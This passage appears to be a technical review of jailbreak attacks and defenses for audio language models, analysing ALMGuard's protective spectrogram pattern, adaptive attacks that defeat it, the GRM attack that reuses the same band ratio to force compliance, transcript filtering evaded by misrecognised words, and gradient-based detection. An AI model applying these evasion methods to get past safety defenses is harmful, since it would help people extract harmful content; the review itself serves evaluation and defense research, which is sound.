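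Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, also add something to the recording, but they optimize it to make the model refuse. It is a counterpart in sound to the protective suffix of Robust Prompt Optimization. The developer prepares one pattern and adds it to the Mel spectrogram of every recording:

1. Take 50 spoken harmful requests and apply three kinds of jailbreak to them.
2. For each of the 128 frequency bands, measure how strongly two losses depend on it. The safety loss is low when the model is likely to reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." The transcription loss is low when Whisper is likely to transcribe the words correctly.
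3. Divide the first measurement by the second and keep the 48 bands with the highest ratios.
4. Search for a single pattern, limited to those bands, that lowers the safety loss across the attacked recordings. No value in the spectrogram may change by more than 0.5.

The score for band f is

s_f = g_f(safety) / (g_f(transcription) + ε)

where each g is the average size of the gradient in that band over time, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is saliency measured by frequency band and for two losses at once. The example below has four bands, of which the defender keeps two. The gradients are invented.

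| Band | Safety gradient | Transcription gradient | Ratio | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | No |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.0 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | No |

Changing Band A would affect safety the most, but it would also make the model worse at recognizing words. Band C ranks first because it has almost no effect on transcription, even though its effect on safety is also small. Ranking bands by a ratio of the two effects can therefore select bands that have little effect on either, and Jin and colleagues found that most bands had small gradients for both losses.

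Limiting the pattern to selected bands greatly reduced the damage to ordinary use. On Qwen2-Audio, the word error rate in transcription was 6.85% with no defense, 8.70% with 48 bands and 26.85% with all 128. Jin and colleagues had first tried adding the transcription loss to the search, but the error rate with all the bands was still 24.73%.

Using more bands helped against some attacks. Attacks in which a language model reworded the request and a synthetic voice then read it succeeded 34.9% of the time with 48 bands and 27.5% with all bands. Against noise spread over the whole recording, 16 bands did about as well as 128.

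These comparisons show that using fewer bands helps, but not that the gradient ratio is a good way to choose them. Showing that would require the pattern to do better than one limited to 48 random bands.

### Results on six attacks

Jin and colleagues tested ALMGuard on four open models with six attacks. The first three attacks in the table add optimized noise, while the others change what the speaker says or the examples that precede it. The last column gives the best result among five simpler defenses: random noise, smoothing, a lower sampling rate, a safety reminder in the prompt, and two example refusals in the prompt. All figures are attack success rates averaged over the four models.

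| Attack | No defense | ALMGuard | Best simpler defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, noise after the request | 53.5% | 4.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvWave, noise over the request | 68.5% | 7.8% | 22.4% |
| Noise before the request | 29.3% | 1.9% | 11.1% |
| PAIR, read aloud | 39.1% | 26.3% | 24.7% |
| Examples of compliance before the request | 18.3% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Persuasion, read aloud | 41.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% |
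| Average | 41.6% | 14.6% | 21.6% |

ALMGuard lowered the average success rate of the three noise attacks from 50.4% to 4.8%, but it lowered the average for the other three attacks only from 32.9% to 24.4%. It was trained on one of those three, the spoken version of PAIR, and still did slightly worse against it than putting two example refusals in the prompt.

ALMGuard's advantage also varied between models. On LLaMA-Omni, it lowered average attack success from 48.2% to 8.1%, compared with 18.2% for the next best defense. On Lyra-Base, the example refusals did better, with 9.1% attack success compared with 13.5% for ALMGuard. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the newest of the four models, the two were nearly equal, at 20.7% for ALMGuard and 21.5% for the example refusals. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

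A pattern limited to fewer bands did not protect Qwen2.5-Omni well against reworded requests, so Jin and colleagues used all 128 bands for this model, which meant dropping the band selection. Spoken persuasion still succeeded 70.3% of the time, down from 77.9%, and answer quality fell from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10.

Some of the noise attacks were easy to disrupt. On Qwen2-Audio, random noise lowered the success rate of the first attack in the table from 86.4% to 3.7%, almost as low as the 3.1% achieved with ALMGuard. From this result alone, a defender might conclude that no optimized pattern was needed.

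### Persuasive speech

When a person or a synthetic voice reads a persuasive prompt aloud, the audio is normal, so a defense that looks for unusual sound can't detect the attack, just as a perplexity filter can't detect a fluent jailbreak. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining ALMGuard with defenses that assess the speaker's intent.

*SARSteer* (2026) finds a refusal direction from text and pushes the model's hidden states along it when the model processes speech. It also uses principal component analysis to identify patterns typical of safe requests and leaves those patterns unchanged, so that the model keeps answering safe requests. Steering methods designed for text had failed on speech because speech and text produce very different hidden states, and safety prompts had made models refuse harmless speech. Jin and colleagues found that a safety reminder raised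 Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.85% to 33.12%, apparently because the model often refused to transcribe ordinary recordings.

A defender could also transcribe the recording and check the text with an ordinary filter. This should work best on noise attacks that leave the words intelligible. In Djanibekov and colleagues' attacked recordings, Whisper got between 6% and 17% of the words wrong, depending on the subject, so most of each request was still readable. But the errors often fell on the most sensitive words. In several requests about making a bomb, "bomb" became "bami", "van" or "bra", and a text filter might let the request through. If the attack uses persuasive speech, even a good transcript is as hard to filter as a persuasive written prompt.

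### An attacker who has the protective pattern

Jin and colleagues also tested ALMGuard against an adaptive attack on LLaMA-Omni. The attacker added ALMGuard's pattern to the recording at every step of the search, so the noise had to work with the pattern in place. The researchers ran the same kind of attack against the other five defenses.

ALMGuard lowered the success rate of the fixed version of this attack from 78.1% to 2.9%. Against the adaptive version, Jin and colleagues report a reduction of only 11.9%. About 66% of the adaptive attacks succeeded if they mean percentage points, as they do elsewhere in the paper (they call a fall from 29.3% to 1.9% a reduction of 27.4%), or about 69% if they mean a relative reduction. Both figures fit their statement that attacks on every other defense succeeded more than 70% of the time.

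ALMGuard did best of the six defenses, but the adaptive attack removed more than four fifths of its protection. Jin and colleagues call this strong robustness, which is hard to accept when about two thirds of the attacks succeed. Including smoothing in the attack's search made the attack more successful than it had been with no defense. Jin and colleagues suggest that smoothing acted like extra variety in training, so the attack's noise worked under more conditions. SPIRIT's noise reduction could have the same effect.

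The pattern is an easy target because it is the same for every recording. An attacker who has a copy can treat the model and the pattern together as a slightly different model. A company could keep its pattern secret and replace it regularly, which would fit the rule that a defender may rely on a small, replaceable secret. But the test doesn't show whether noise optimized against one pattern also works against another. Jin and colleagues found that the highest-ranked bands were similar across their four models, so an attacker might be able to train a useful copy. On images, attackers who trained their own copy of a secret detector usually got past the original.

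### What the generalization theorem guarantees

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that ALMGuard should work on attacks it has not seen. With probability at least 1 − α,

true average loss ≤ average loss on the training attacks + √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

where n is the number of training attacks. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample can be from the true average. With 50 requests and three attacks, n is at most 150. For 95% confidence, the last term is then about 0.11.

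The inequality requires a pattern chosen before seeing the sample, but ALMGuard finds its pattern by searching on that same sample. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, someone will almost certainly get at least nine right, but that person's next ten guesses will be no better than anyone else's. With 48 bands and 3,000 time steps, ALMGuard's pattern has 144,000 adjustable values and at most 150 examples to fit, so a low loss on those examples could partly reflect overfitting. The theorem would apply if the final pattern were tested on a new set of attacks.

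The theorem also assumes that the training attacks are independent samples of the attacks the model will face in use. The 150 recordings come from only 50 requests, so they aren't independent. More importantly, an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from a fixed collection. The adaptive test shows what happens when the attacker responds to the defense, which the theorem's bound doesn't cover.

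Even if these assumptions held, the guarantee would be weak. To keep the loss between 0 and 1, the proof averages it over the tokens of the refusal and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. A scaled loss of 0.11 then corresponds to a probability of about 27% per token. Because the target refusal is about ten tokens long, the model could satisfy the bound while giving that exact reply only about twice in a million tries. The scaled loss can also exceed 1, because a token's negative log probability has no upper limit. For a token with a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8, which is already more than 11.9.

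A second result bounds the harm to ordinary use:

change in loss ≤ G · L · k · T · 0.5

Here k is the number of bands, T is the number of time steps, and G and L describe how sensitive the language model and the encoder are to small changes. With 48 bands and 3,000 steps, the last three factors multiply to 72,000. Jin and colleagues argue that G and L should be moderate but do not estimate them, so the formula gives no usable number. The transcription tests are much better evidence that the harm is small.

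### The same ratio in an attack

In *ALMGuard*, the ratio identifies bands where a defender can make refusal more likely without garbling the words. Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, use it to find bands where an attacker can make compliance more likely:

score = g(jailbreak) / (g(transcription) + ε)

The jailbreak loss is an affirmation loss that replaces ALMGuard's safety loss. Wang and colleagues cite ALMGuard as evidence that changing a few bands can strongly affect a model's safety, and they took from it their limit of 0.5 on each change. They also used 48 bands on most models.

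The two losses should give similar rankings of the bands. Suppose a model can only comply, with probability p, or refuse, with probability 1 − p. Any small change to a band that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The gradients of the two losses then differ only by a factor of −p/(1 − p), which is the same in every band, so both losses rank the bands identically for any one recording. Real models can give many other replies, and both methods combine results from many recordings, so the rankings will match less closely in practice. But the ratio measures how sensitive a model is to each band and ignores the sign, so an attacker can use it as well as a defender.

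On four open models, harmful requests succeeded 17.8% of the time when read aloud unchanged and 88.5% of the time with the attack. The automatic judge counted 18 successes in 20 sampled replies from Qwen2-Audio, and three human judges averaged 17.3, so the automatic judge's errors don't seem to explain the high rate.

Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison with random bands that ALMGuard lacks. All the results below are for Qwen2-Audio.

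| Bands changed | Attack success | Words wrong in ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| 48 with the highest ratios | 92.3% | 3.59% |
| 48 chosen at random | 82.7% | 4.12% |
| All 128 | 78.9% | 13.72% |

Switching from all the bands to 48 random ones removed most of the transcription errors but raised attack success by only about four points. Choosing the bands by the ratio raised attack success by about ten more points, or 10 of the 104 test requests, and slightly improved transcription. This suggests that the ratio is useful to ALMGuard too, although a defender's pattern could depend less on which bands are chosen.

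Random noise barely reduced this attack's success on Qwen2-Audio, from 92.3% to 91.4%, although it had stopped nearly all of the first attack that Jin and colleagues tried on the same model. Smoothing lowered the new attack's success to 56.7%. Wang and colleagues had not adapted the attack to either defense, and they did not test it against ALMGuard.

The attack is limited because it changes the spectrogram inside the model instead of the sound reaching a microphone, and it requires the model's weights. Wang and colleagues did not test it with real loudspeakers. Noise optimized for one model usually worked less well on others.

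### Whether a defender could use gradient concentration

Saliency in a recording can also be measured over time. The first layers of an audio encoder turn each short stretch of sound into one vector, which Fang and colleagues call an audio token. They measured how much of the attack's gradient fell on each one:

energy of token i = sum of (∂L/∂xₛ)² over the sound values xₛ in its stretch

On Qwen3-Omni, a newer model with 30 billion weights, the recordings averaged 60 audio tokens. About 16% of the tokens accounted for 90% of the gradient energy summed over the whole attack, and a single token accounted for 23% on average. On Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni, 12% and 10% of the tokens, respectively, accounted for 90% of the energy.

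Squaring the gradient makes it look more concentrated than it is, because a token whose gradients are three times as large as another's has nine times the energy. The 16% figure also describes the whole attack, but a defender receives only the finished recording. At the end of the attack, about 24% of the tokens held 90% of the gradient energy on Qwen3-Omni, and the shares on the other two models were similar.

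A defender could try to repair the recording by weakening its most salient stretches, as Token Highlighter does with words. When Fang and colleagues removed a finished attack's noise from all but the quarter of tokens with the most gradient energy, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time on Qwen3-Omni. Removing part of the noise can therefore stop an attack that wasn't prepared for it. But the attack also needed the noise in the less salient stretches, so a defender who cleaned only the most salient ones might leave much of the attack in place. An attacker who expects to lose part of the noise may also be able to plan for it. When the attack was limited to a quarter of the tokens at each step from the beginning, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 87% without the limit.

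A detector could instead flag recordings whose gradient is unusually concentrated in a few stretches. Fang and colleagues studied only harmful requests under attack, so their results don't show whether harmless speech differs. A few stretches of ordinary speech may also have most of the influence on whether the model begins with a compliant phrase, as a few words often do in harmless text. To test this detector, someone would need to measure concentration in ordinary recordings from many speakers, with background noise and pauses, and set a threshold for an acceptable false positive rate. They would then need to attack the detector with a loss that also rewards spreading the gradient evenly.

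Concentrating the attack on fewer tokens doesn't save much computation in adversarial training either. On Qwen3-Omni, the attack limited to a quarter of the tokens needed an average of 323 steps, compared with 257 for the full attack, and each step still required the gradient for the whole recording.
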